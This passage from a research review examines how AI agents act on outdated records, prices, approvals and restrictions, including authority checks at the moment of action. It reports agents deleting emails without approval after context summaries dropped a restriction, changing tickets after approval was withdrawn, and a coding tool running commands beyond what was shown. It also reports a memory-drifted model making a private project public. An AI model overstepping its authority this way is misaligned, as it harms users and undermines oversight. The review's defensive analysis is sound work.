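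CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came on questions that asked about the old belief or assumed it. Where the agent had to apply the change unprompted, CUPMEM reached only 37.5%, compared with 63.0% for Gemini without a memory system. Gemini is a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, so this doesn't show that CUPMEM is worse than no memory. Still, the 37.5% score shows that deciding which records are current leaves much of the problem unsolved.

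### Links between facts

A program can find knock-on changes more reliably if it stores links from each fact to whatever depends on it, as Wang and colleagues' PACMI system does. Suppose an agent planning a trip learns that Hotel X is sold out on 10 January. PACMI marks the outdated memory as superseded. It then follows the links, marks a claim based on that memory as needing verification, and keeps a decision based on that claim only as history. A similar memory that doesn't depend on the outdated one stays active.

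A "needs verification" mark suits changes that may be temporary. If someone breaks a leg, a record that they cycle to work could be wrong in May but right again by August.

PACMI answered 297 of 300 test questions correctly, compared with 271 for the best alternative. The difference came from questions that assumed an outdated fact. Before PACMI's agent answers, a model separately checks the question against the superseded and current facts and points out any outdated assumption. Without this check, PACMI got 50 of the 100 questions with outdated assumptions wrong, instead of 3.

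Following the links made less difference to the answers. When the agent didn't follow them, errors rose from 3 to 11 across all 300 questions, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.0574). Each test case had only six old memories and the context had room for five entries, so the agent usually saw the new information anyway. Links may matter more in a large store, where a search could return a dependent plan without the new information that invalidates it.

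The researchers also supplied the links. A deployed agent would have to infer them from text, which is harder, or save them as it works. Saving them seems practical for decision records, because the program around the agent can log which lookups and records were in the context when the agent decided.

### Judging by elapsed time

An agent often has one old record and nothing newer to compare it with. It must then decide whether to check again, based on how much time has passed and how fast such facts tend to change. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this judgement in 76 scenarios, from stock markets to archives. Each conversation ended with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. The researchers varied the time before that question and kept the 3,016 cases in which people clearly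 agreed on what to do.

They scored 18 models on how often they made the same choice as people, with equal weight on cases where people wanted a new tool call and cases where they didn't. Random guessing would score 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. For most models, the timestamps led to more tool calls in both kinds of case.

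Timestamps helped far more in Murshed's test because the models there only had to choose the later of two dated values. A lone timestamp doesn't help unless the agent also considers how quickly the fact goes out of date. Qwen3 reasoning models mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of their traces. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, as if estimating elapsed time from the number of messages.

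A general reminder that time had passed made little or no difference. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially but helped most other models very little. Training on people's choices greatly improved the small open models that Cheng and colleagues tried. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may judge time better.

An expiry time takes this judgement away from the model. A designer decides how long each kind of fact counts as current, and the program hides or flags a record once that time is up. A share price might expire in seconds and a shop's address in a year. Some facts will still change before their records expire, so an expiry time reduces the risk of using outdated facts but doesn't remove it.

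### Rereading before acting

The most direct remedy is to reread the source. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when agents must decide for themselves whether to do so. In 40 question-answering tasks, they altered a fact in a file, let the agent read the file, and then restored the original text. An agent recovered if its final answer matched the restored file. The figures show in how many of the 40 tasks each model recovered.

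| What the agent received | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| An alert that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A required look at the changes | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Automatic repair of the context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The automatic repair comes from Concord, a program that links each observation in the context to its source. If the source changes slightly, Concord updates the observation in place. For a larger change, it removes the old text and prompts the agent to reread the file. Automatic repair used 46.4% fewer tokens than the version that required agents to look at the changes.

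The unaided scores may overstate the models' ability, because the restored facts were true and a model could have known some of them from training. Concord's task was also easy in one respect, because every change went through a tool it monitored. A supplier won't usually tell a customer's agent that a price has gone up, so a program has to check sources like this at intervals or just before the agent acts.

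Even if a program checks a source just before acting, the source can change again before the program acts. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, forced such changes during sixteen kinds of database operation, such as restarting a job or publishing a file. A program that checked and then wrote in a separate step made unsafe changes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as a program that didn't check at all.

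The database can close the gap by making the check part of the write, so that the change goes through only if a stated condition still holds. The condition might be that the record's version number hasn't changed since the agent read it, or that the specific facts that make the action safe are still true. Both kinds of condition prevented every unsafe change in the main test. But the version check also blocked the action after 80% of harmless changes, such as an update to an audit field, while the check on the relevant facts never blocked it after a harmless change.

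A check on the relevant facts catches only the hazards its conditions cover. The researchers tried five further hazards outside their conditions, and all five got through. Version checks can also fail if the model supplies the version number. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes that number happened to match the changed record. Zheng and colleagues recommend that the program, not the model, keep track of the version.

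A purchasing agent could apply the same idea by sending a maximum price with its order, if the supplier's system accepts one. The order would still go through after a price cut or a small rise, but it would fail if the price had risen above the maximum.

### When rereading is worth the cost

If rereading were free, an agent could do it before every action. Some checks do cost something, such as a fee, a delay or an employee's time. Suppose a fact changes at random at an average rate $r$. The chance that it has changed at least once in the time $t$ since the last reading is $1 - e^{-rt}$. If acting on an outdated value loses $L$ and a check costs $c$, rereading pays once

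$$(1 - e^{-rt})\,L > c, \qquad \text{that is, once} \qquad t > \frac{-\ln(1 - c/L)}{r}.$$

In a made-up example, the loss is £200 and a check costs £5, so $c/L$ is 0.025 and the numerator is about 0.0253. A price that changes once a month on average then needs rereading after 0.0253 months, or about 18 hours. The table also includes a much cheaper check, such as an automatic lookup that costs a penny.

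| How often the fact changes | £5 check | 1p check |
|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 18 hours | 2 minutes |
| Once in ten years | 3 months | 4 hours |

These times can serve as expiry times. They also suggest that an agent with a cheap lookup should recheck almost any price before it spends money. A check is never worthwhile if it costs at least as much as the possible loss.

The formula assumes that changes come at a steady, known rate and that the time since the last change makes no difference. These assumptions are wrong for a supplier that publishes a new price list on the first of each month. A price read on the 31st can be out of date a day later, while one read on the 2nd should last four weeks. Here the program should store the date of the next list.

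The calculation also assumes that every change causes the full loss. If only one price change in ten would alter the decision, such a change happens on average once every ten months, and the £5 check becomes worthwhile after nearly eight days instead of 18 hours. The loss depends on the action. A wrong price may cost nothing in a rough budget and £200 in an order, so a record that is recent enough for the budget can be too old for the order.

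Finally, the formula assumes that the source is correct, that nothing changes before the agent acts, and that the agent uses what it finds. The last assumption is doubtful if the old value stays in the context. Suppose an agent acts on a newly read price only 30 times in 55, the rate Mishra and Mishra measured for values from memory. Each £5 check then prevents little more than half of the expected loss, and the break-even point moves from 18 to about 34 hours. A program that removes the old price when the new one arrives would make the check worth more.

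## Outdated approvals and permissions

By September, the purchasing agent's spending limit and its £900 price are both outdated. The agent can update the price by rereading the source, but it has to wait for the finance manager, or someone else with the authority, to grant a new spending limit.

### Approvals and records of approvals

A person gives an approval at a particular time. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines an approval as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or expands an existing grant. A grant gives an agent part of the user's authority under stated conditions. The March record is a report that the finance manager granted a limit, not an approval or a grant itself, and it stays true after the limit ends.

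The agent can still use the report as evidence of who approves laptop purchases, how much they allowed last time, and whom to ask now. Zhou and Zhang likewise distinguish information that helps an agent decide from the authority to permit something. In their example, an agent may look up the authorised recipient of a report in a trusted directory, but it can't treat the directory as approval to send the report to anyone else.

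Approvals relayed by other agents raise the same problem. Suppose an agent that plans office moves tells the purchasing agent, "Finance has approved 40 laptops." The planning agent may have misread an email, left out a condition, or found the record from March. If it can't approve the order itself, its message is only a report that someone else did, and the purchasing agent should confirm the approval with finance.

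In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a human and to what that human delegated. In a well-designed chain of agents, each agent can pass on no more authority than it received. The review found few documented deployments that reliably meet its requirements from end to end.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its models. It names three main types of principal, the parties whose instructions count: Anthropic, operators (who build products on the model) and users. An agent that only relays a message from a principal doesn't gain that principal's authority.

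OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses a chain of command to reconcile conflicting instructions. Instructions can come from OpenAI, developers or users, and each has an authority level, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). An early version of the Model Spec, quoted in the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, ranked tools below all three. By default, it told the model to treat instructions in tool outputs, attached files and quoted text as information.

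Under that rule, an agent that fetches a stored record with a tool can use it as evidence that finance approved a purchase, but not as permission for a new one. If a developer's program instead pastes the same record into the system prompt, as Agno's decision log does, the text appears among the developer's own instructions, and a model could reasonably give it more weight than it deserves.

### Five ways for authority to lapse

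The table shows how the March limit could have ended and what the agent would need to know to notice.

| How authority lapses | Example | What the agent needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| It expires | The first quarter ends | The end date |
| Someone revokes it | The finance manager freezes spending on 20 March | The grant's current status |
| The agent uses it up | Orders reach £50,000 in total | The running total |
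| Its purpose is fulfilled | The limit was for equipping the trial, which now has its laptops | The purpose |
| A condition behind it fails | The company cancels the trial | The condition, and whether it still holds |

The agent can find an expiry date in the original grant. The other four depend on later events, so a record from 3 March can't show whether those events have happened. The running total matters as soon as the next day. The first order cost £36,000 and left £14,000, so a second identical order would have exceeded the limit.

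Lawyers have long dealt with similar problems between people. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out American rules for people who act as agents for someone else, called the principal. Under section 3.09, an agent's authority ends on the terms the two agreed, or when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer consent. Under section 3.10, the principal can also revoke the authority, and the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice.

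### A supplier that left the register

A hypothetical case from Claudia Koon Ghee Wee, writing for the Society for Computers and Law, shows how a condition can fail unnoticed. A business lets an agent place orders of up to £50,000 each with approved suppliers. At first, the agent checks a live supplier register before every order. A later update, meant to reduce delays, lets it rely on the approval status stored when each supplier joined. The update passes technical review. Months later, a supplier fails due diligence and the business removes it from the register, but the agent still places a £40,000 order with it.

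The mandate passes four of the five tests. It hasn't expired, nobody has revoked it, a per-order limit can't be used up, and the business still needs supplies. The order is also £10,000 below the limit. But the mandate covers only approved suppliers, and this supplier has lost its approval. The agent could have discovered this by checking the register, so the supplier's approval status is both external state and a condition of the agent's authority.

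Wee is mainly concerned with the earlier update. The business had authorized an agent that checked the register live, and the update removed that safeguard without anyone deciding that the authorization should continue. Wee argues that the mandate should have gone back for review then, months before the disputed order. That seems a sensible rule, but it doesn't imply that every order after the update lacked authority, since those placed before the disputed one went to suppliers that were still approved.

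To make such reviews possible, Wee recommends a dated record of the mandate. It would state the agent's purpose, the limits on its discretion, the safeguards behind those limits, and the kinds of change the business expects. It would also name the system version the business approved and a person responsible for the mandate, usually the budget holder. That person would review any change to a listed safeguard before release. Most security patches would not need this review. Without such a record, reviewers tend to compare each release with the previous one, so an agent can move far from the approved version through a series of small changes.

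The business may have to honour an order that its agent had no authority to place. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, a third party can rely on an agent's apparent authority as long as it reasonably believes that the agent still has actual authority. Wee reports that English law has the same rule. Suppliers see the same account and ordering channel before and after a mandate ends, so they may have no reason to doubt the agent's authority. The removed supplier would have a weaker claim if it knew that it was no longer on the register and that orders required registration.

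These rules apply to AI agents only by analogy. Wee cites the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who argues that an AI system is an instrument of the business and not an agent in the legal sense.

### Probable permission

Suppose the September agent finds records of three earlier laptop purchases, all approved by the finance manager, and estimates a 95% chance that the manager would approve this one too. It should still ask before going ahead.

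When an agent relies on a recorded price, a 95% chance of being right may be enough, and the formula for rereading compares the harm from an error with the effort of a check. Permission is different because a spending limit reserves a decision for a particular person. If the agent orders whenever it expects approval, the manager decides only the cases the agent finds hard to predict, and the agent's confidence replaces the amount spent as the threshold. The manager may also know something that isn't in any record, such as a hiring freeze to be announced next week. Even if the agent's 95% estimate is accurate, the manager would have refused about ten of every 200 orders placed this way.

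The agent's estimate of what a manager would say may also be unreliable. In the refund experiments, the recorded outcomes of past cases strongly influenced decisions on borderline requests. The estimate could be just as sensitive to the records the agent sees, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The strongest objection is that it seems unfair to demand certainty from an AI agent when human agents can act on a reasonable belief. Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, human agents have actual authority if, when they act, they reasonably believe that the principal wants them to do so. A buyer who reasonably misunderstands an instruction therefore still has authority for the purchase. A stricter rule would make it hard for people to work for one another, because no instruction covers every case.

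But section 2.01 also requires the belief to accord with what the principal has communicated to the agent. The manager communicated a spending limit for the first quarter. An agent might reasonably conclude that it could spend part of the limit on delivery charges or a slightly different laptop, but the same message probably couldn't support a purchase in September. If the manager had said "keep replacing laptops as they wear out", a September purchase might well be reasonable.

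Section 3.09 applies a similar standard to when authority ends. A buyer who learns in February that the company has cancelled the trial should probably conclude that the manager no longer wants the laptops, even though the limit runs until 31 March. So an agent may properly predict its principal's wishes to interpret an unclear grant or to notice that an existing one has ended, but predicting that the manager would grant a new limit doesn't create one.

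### Checking at the moment of action

An approval can lapse between the agent's last check and the action itself. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes that the service that carries out an action should check its authority in the same step. The check passes only if, at that moment, there is a live grant, the facts it depended on are still true, and any work that had to come first is finished. The request must also match what the grant names, and the task it belongs to must not have been cancelled.

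The grant therefore has to specify the exact action, including its target and contents. Approval to change support ticket 42 doesn't cover ticket 99, even if nothing about either ticket has changed. For the laptops, the grant might specify the supplier, model, quantity and maximum price, none of which the word "approved" in a record provides.

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for two coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and a general-purpose agent, OpenClaw. In each case, the product did something other than what someone had approved. In twelve cases, nothing had changed since the approval, but it had never covered what the product did. One product, for example, displayed a command and then ran it with arguments it hadn't shown. In the other five, the product still relied on the approval after something had changed. For example, someone approved a script, and the product later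 ran a rewritten version of it.

The vendors have fixed all 17 flaws. Thirteen were in OpenClaw, and the study included only flaws that met its selection rules, so the count doesn't measure how common each kind is across agents. Still, expiry dates alone would not have prevented the twelve cases in which the approval was too narrow from the start.

Checking each part of an approval separately can also go wrong. Suppose the manager approves an order at £900 per laptop, and S then raises its quote to £980. The manager approves the new price but later withdraws that approval, forgetting to withdraw the first one. A program that checks whether any approval is still in force will find the one for £900. If it then checks whether £980 is the current price, the order passes both checks, although nobody currently approves it at £980. To prevent this, the program has to check that an approval still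 in force was given for the current quote.

Version numbers are a simple way to detect outdated permissions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a system that raises a version number whenever an agent's authority changes. Suppose an agent queues a trade under version 41, and the system then lowers the agent's trading limit and moves to version 42. When the trade reaches the front of the queue, the system rejects it and requires a new authorisation. Changes that don't affect the agent's authority leave the number the same. This should avoid some of the needless refusals that checking a database record's version can cause, provided the system correctly recognises which changes matter. Shajari tested the method only with a simulated broker.

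Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice changes in authority by themselves. Five models each worked on 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as an updated ticket. The system prompt allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each task, the test program withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised change.

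| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The three strongest models almost always stopped when they received a notice. With only a status tool, GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet checked in 12 of 36 and Fable in 13 of 27. (Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter blocked some requests.) So a developer can't assume that a capable agent will check for a revocation just because it can. When the service itself enforced the rule, no unauthorised change went through.

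The study counts the action in some of these runs as unauthorised, but under section 3.10 a human agent with no notice of the revocation would still have actual authority to take it. That rule protects agents who haven't heard about a revocation, but a service that can check the approval system as it acts needs that protection less.

Ordinary performance tests can miss agents acting on withdrawn approvals. Santos-Grueiro added revocable approvals to three tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service work, and withdrew them just before the agent made its first change. Four of the five models completed all three tasks anyway, and the benchmark's scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

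Checking an approval and acting on it in a single step is harder when one service holds the approval and another holds the thing to be changed. In that case, Santos-Grueiro's approval service issues a single-use permit that covers only the exact action and expires after a set time. If the manager revokes the approval, the agent can still use the permit until it expires.

### The cost of asking

An agent could avoid most of these problems by asking someone before every action. But a manager who gets fifty requests a day may start approving them without reading them, or switch on a setting that approves them all. This seems likely, given how people click through long series of permission prompts, and it would make the agent less safe than one that asked only about important actions.

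In September 2026, Meta's agent Muse accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address, Mint reports. Robb later realised that he had set a permission to "Always", but he had thought Muse would still ask him before accepting an offer. Meta maintained that Muse had not breached its privacy controls, but said it would make the permission prompt clearer. The price had also been displayed incorrectly. Nothing in the report suggests that too many prompts had led Robb to choose "Always", so the case shows the danger of blanket approval but not why people give it.

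Robb seems to have understood the permission's scope differently from Muse's designers. "Always" leaves unclear which items the agent may sell, the lowest price it may accept, and whether it may share an address. A narrower permission could have let Muse accept any offer for this keyboard above a chosen price and required it to ask about everything else.

Standing permissions can work if they have limits like these. Santos-Grueiro accepts a rule such as "Allow Always" if the service that issues it has recorded a scope covering the whole action and derives a grant for each action from that scope. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that applies a user's standing rules first and passes the remaining requests to an assistant, which can consult the user. The March limit similarly let the agent buy laptops without asking, up to a stated amount and until a stated date. But someone has to write such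 rules in advance and will probably fail to foresee some cases.

### Preferences that become instructions

An agent can also apply a stored preference to decisions that the user never meant it to cover. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose stored memories mention a habit of skimming novels. The user asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue with a tool that has "quick" and "comprehensive" settings for checking the data. The user's habit of skimming novels is not a reason to skip the comprehensive check.

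Dabas and colleagues built 105 such scenarios from seven professional fields, including healthcare and finance. The memories described harmless personal tendencies, such as impatience, thrift or a tolerance for risk. The researchers ran each scenario without memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that showed one of these tendencies. Let $P^*$ be the tool settings that matter for the task, and $D_c$ the ones that changed from their no-memory value to a worse one under condition $c$. The degradation rate and the drift are

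$$r_c = \frac{|D_c|}{|P^*|}, \qquad \Delta = r_b - r_n,$$

where $b$ stands for the biased memories and $n$ for the neutral ones. If a tool had four important settings and the biased memories worsened two while the neutral memories worsened none, the drift would be 0.5. Comparing the two kinds of memory separates the effect of the preference from the effect of having any memories at all.

All eight models drifted. Their degradation rates were 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. They also drifted when they received the memories through three widely used memory systems, which often dropped the personal context and stored the preference as a general instruction. Keeping the context would not have solved the problem, because the models drifted in the main test even though the memories stated it in full.

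These rates measure how vulnerable the models are, and are only weak evidence of how often drift happens in practice. A language model rewrote each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. It could see the tool's settings while writing the memories, so some memories used the same words as the settings. When the researchers swapped in memories from other scenarios that didn't share those words, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift and GPT-5.4 kept 41%.

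Dabas and colleagues also used an automated scanner to search 6,062 real tools from a public registry for vulnerable settings, and it flagged 10% of them. They tried to induce drift in 50 of the flagged tools and 50 of the others, using copies so that nothing real would change. They succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others. In one case, a memory about tolerance for risk led the model to make a private code project public.

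Instructing GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced its degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the neutral rate of 0.07. A separate filter removed every biased memory from the scenarios, where the user's personal and professional lives had nothing in common. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories. One relevant memory was that the user followed Peter Singer's ethics, which implies they are vegetarian and so matters for planning meals.

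### Restrictions lost in summaries

An AI agent can lose track of a restriction that still applies. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent reportedly deleted emails from a user's inbox without approval. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* on that incident. They studied compaction, where a program replaces a long conversation with a summary.

In one experiment, an agent running on gpt-oss-120b was asked to review an inbox and suggest deletions, and told, "don't act until I tell you to." Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the program summarised it. The agent then received a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion. It deleted nothing before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. When the new message repeated the restriction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

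The summary kept the restriction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). These percentages are calculated from the reported counts, and the sessions are not 100 independent trials because they came from 20 random seeds with five follow-up messages each. In one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, an error that repeating the restriction would not correct.

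In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models in 1,323 simulated sessions, 189 under each of seven conditions. Except in a no-rule condition, the agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later a request that would break it. Agents broke the rule in none of the sessions where they could see the full conversation, but in 30% of those where they saw a summary instead. With no rule, they carried out the request in 47% of sessions. In a larger set of summarised sessions, a language model judged whether the rule had survived in the summary. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where it had survived and in 38% of the 315 where it had not.

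Summaries raised violations of company rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms, such as not deleting a live database, by only 6. Models have probably learned the general norms in training, but an agent has access to a company's spending limit only if the limit is in its context. Violations of the rule against purchases above $100 rose by 43 points.

The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the agent that read it. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of sessions after reading its own summaries and in 53% after reading DeepSeek's, although each figure comes from only 15 sessions. Chen also made the summaries deliberately short, and the headline figure of 30% depends heavily on the word limit. Agents broke the rules in 28% of sessions when the limit was 15 words and in 7% when it was 300.

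Summaries seem to keep more restrictions from real conversations than from artificial ones. Wang and colleagues placed single restrictions in contexts of about 100,000 tokens, many of them assembled from unrelated conversations, and the summaries kept 17% of the restrictions on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries of 44 real coding sessions kept about 81% of users' constraints. But those summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what not to do roughly six times as often as specifications of what to build. A summary that follows this pattern could keep "may spend £50,000 on laptops" and drop "in the first quarter only".

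Summaries can also introduce instructions or supposed facts that nothing in the conversation supports. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced each of 35 failed runs to the action that caused it to fail. In 29 of them, the agent took that action to carry out a specific entry in the summary. After compaction, the agent couldn't tell which entries the original conversation supported and which the summarising model had inferred.

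A program can protect restrictions by storing them separately and adding them back after each summary. This raised the share of restrictions kept to over 90% in Wang and colleagues' three main tests. In Chen's main test, it eliminated violations in all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. The agents didn't become overcautious, and completed 99% of 84 permitted actions. Keeping a rule in the system prompt worked equally well in Chen's tests, because the program never summarised that part of the context.

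A protected restriction can go out of date. If the user approves deleting ten emails but the program keeps adding back "don't act until I tell you to", the agent may refuse to delete them. The program therefore has to record which restrictions and permissions the user has changed or withdrawn.

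## Whether past records should supply only reasoning

A developer could stop the September agent from relying on the expired spending limit by withholding it, and could also withhold the March price and the decision to buy from S. The agent would then receive only the reasoning structure and would have to get everything else from current sources.

Nobody seems to have published this proposal in full, so this version is reconstructed from systems that implement parts of it. The closest is probably the memory for teams of agents described in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026). A model writes each memory as one short rule, with observable conditions for using or avoiding it. The model is instructed to replace names, values and constants with general descriptions, to omit literal answers, and not to use later results to invent reasons that the agent didn't have when it acted. The full proposal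 would treat approvals the same way and tell the agent where to find current values.

*ABACUS* (2026) also separates reasoning from changing facts. One model designs a procedure once, and a smaller model with fixed weights applies it to many murder mysteries and similar stories. The procedure determines how the judgements depend on each other, while the smaller model supplies the facts of each story. The paper reports that procedures improved the smaller model's results and also worked with other models. But a mystery story contains the facts the model needs, whereas a purchasing agent has to find them.

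The argument for passing on only reasoning has four premises:

1. Anything in an agent's context can influence its decision, whether or not it should.
2. Authority and external state can change without leaving any sign in the record.
3. Reasoning goes out of date more slowly than prices and approvals do.
4. The agent can get current values from a live source.

If all four premises are true, an old price is little use to the agent, which can look up a better one, and the old price may do harm. The reasoning would still be useful. Leaving out the recorded outcome needs a separate argument, because an outcome doesn't go out of date. That argument relies on the first premise and on the refund experiments, where changing recorded outcomes changed decisions that a written policy was supposed to settle.

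### Older versions of the idea

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Jaime Carbonell described two ways for a program to reuse a solved problem. The program could modify the old solution to fit the new problem. Or it could store the steps that led to the solution, including the options it considered and its reasons for choosing among them, and then replay those steps. Carbonell called this second method derivational analogy. At each step, the program checks whether the old reason still holds, and reconsiders the choice if it doesn't.

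A program that modified the March solution would start from an order with S and perhaps change the price. If it replayed the reasoning instead, it would reach "choose S, because only S can deliver in time", find that another supplier is now faster, and reconsider the choice. It needs the original reason in detail to do this, because an instruction to compare suppliers wouldn't show that the choice of S had depended on delivery time.

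Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system also keeps the particulars, storing each belief with its justifications, which are the other beliefs that support it. When a belief loses its support, the system stops treating it as current, along with any belief that depended on it alone. The belief stays stored and can become current again if its support returns.

*Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) recommends something similar for language models. A program should record each decision with its times and dependencies, pass on relevant news until it is too late to revise the decision, and check when each change takes effect. The paper tested this on artificial streams of decisions. One limit is that the program can link news to a decision only through the dependencies it recorded. If a developer deleted the delivery times from the March record, the program couldn't tell that a faster supplier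 affects that decision.

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) explains that lawyers usually treat a case's holding as the rule for later cases and its facts as an example of how to apply that rule, but that separating the two is harder than it looks. The March purchase, for example, fits both "use whichever supplier can meet the deadline" and "use S when an order is urgent". Whoever extracts the reasoning has to choose one, and nobody can check that choice later if only the extracted rule is kept.

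Courts also need to know how past cases ended. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) describes the philosopher John Horty's model of precedent, in which a new case must end like an old one if it is at least as strong for the side that won the old one. Suppose a company won a trade secrets case because it had taken security measures, even though it had disclosed the secret to outsiders and the product could be reverse-engineered. If the same facts arise again, and this time the defendant also obtained the secret by deception, the company should win again, but a court can only reach that conclusion this way if it knows the company won the first case.

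Legal systems handle outdated precedents by tracking whether they still bind. In Di Florio and colleagues' model of the English courts, a decision can bind only later cases in courts over which the deciding court has binding authority. It loses its force if a court with the power to overrule it decides a relevant case the other way. Lawyers can still read an overruled case, but they know it no longer binds. This suggests that old approvals could be marked as lapsed instead of hidden.

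### Reasoning can also mislead

The first premise applies to reasoning too, because reasoning is also text in the context. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested this on two small Qwen models that moved files, using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start. The models never moved the locked file when they reasoned for themselves. When they were given reasoning written for the prompt in which the file was unlocked, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104.

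Removing the outdated value may not prevent this. When the researchers edited only the explicit statements about the lock in a model's reasoning, the action changed in just one pair. The rest of the reasoning still led to the same move. Similarly, if a record omits "S charges £900", every other sentence may still support choosing S.

The experiment used full reasoning from within a single task, not a short procedure from an earlier one. A procedure such as "Check whether the file is locked before moving it" doesn't favour either moving the file or leaving it. So the result is mainly a reason not to store the agent's original reasoning with the numbers blanked out. Someone has to rewrite that reasoning as questions and checks.

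### Procedures go out of date too

The third premise is probably true of many procedures, but a procedure also depends on the facts of its original case. The March agent asked about delivery first because a trial was about to begin. With no deadline in September, it might be better for the agent to ask about price first. The company might also have adopted a new rule since then, such as requiring two quotes.

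A procedure with several steps can go out of date sooner than any one of them. As in the formula for rereading, suppose that changes come at random at a steady rate. If the price changes once a month on average, the chance that it is the same after six months is $e^{-6}$, or about 0.2%. If each of the procedure's four steps changes once in five years, the chance that all four are the same is

$$e^{-4 \times 6/60} = e^{-0.4} \approx 67\%.$$

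These rates are invented. They support the premise, since the procedure lasts far longer than the price, but under them there is still a one-in-three chance that some step has changed.

The agent can check a price by asking for a quote, but it may have no way to check a procedure. If the company has a written purchasing policy, the agent should read that instead of relying on a procedure drawn from a March purchase. Stored reasoning is most useful when no such policy exists, but then the agent has nothing current to compare it with.

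In *After the Fix*, Zhang and Lin (2026) tested which parts of an earlier task remain useful. An agent failed a task, received feedback, and tried again until an evaluator accepted the result. In other runs, agents then attempted a related task with different accounts of the first one. The table shows how often they succeeded in two sets of 100 task pairs. All runs used DeepSeek models.

| What the agent received about the accepted task | ThinkingBox (insurance, consulting) | APEX, text only (banking, law, consulting) |
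|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42% | 47% |
| A description of the final state | 36% | 47% |
| That description and abstract procedures | 64% | 45% |
| That description and the full history | 67% | 45% |
| That description and a summary of results and main actions | 56% | 40% |
| All of the previous row and the accepted actions | 67% | 52% |

In ThinkingBox, the abstract procedures came within three points of the full history, and the study didn't establish that this gap was real. The procedures included constraints, checks and ways to correct errors, so they are close to what the proposal would pass on. The final state alone didn't help. Much of the benefit probably came from a rule that an agent must open a ticket before acting and close it afterwards. In one pair, the two customers differed in eligibility, and the agent with the corrected procedures gave the right answer for the second customer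 and handled the ticket properly.

None of the accounts clearly helped in APEX, and one failure there involved an earlier approval. A new request asked for mid-year discounting, which values a business as if each year's cash arrives halfway through the year. The stored procedures described a different method as approved by the user. The agent calculated both answers and chose the one based on the old approval. Agents with no memory of the earlier task got the new one right. Converting a history into procedures therefore doesn't necessarily remove the authority of past approvals. Zhang and Lin chose such cases by hand, and they don't claim to know how common the cases are or that the word "approved" caused this error.

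Showing the actions also had advantages over describing them. In one ThinkingBox task, the summary included an instruction to set the ticket's type, but the agent followed it only when it could also see the earlier actions. A reasoning structure for buying laptops might likewise include the step "confirm the limit" without showing which system to query or what a valid reply looks like.

### When a live source is missing

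The second premise is hard to dispute, but it doesn't follow that a record should omit authority altogether. The September agent can still use an old approval to find out whom to ask for a new one.

The fourth premise fails more often. A supplier might quote prices only by phone, or its system might be down. Some facts exist only in the record, such as a delivery promise made in conversation. An agent that knows neither the current price nor the March price may have to stop or may guess from its training. For a rough budget, the March price of £900 would be better than a guess.

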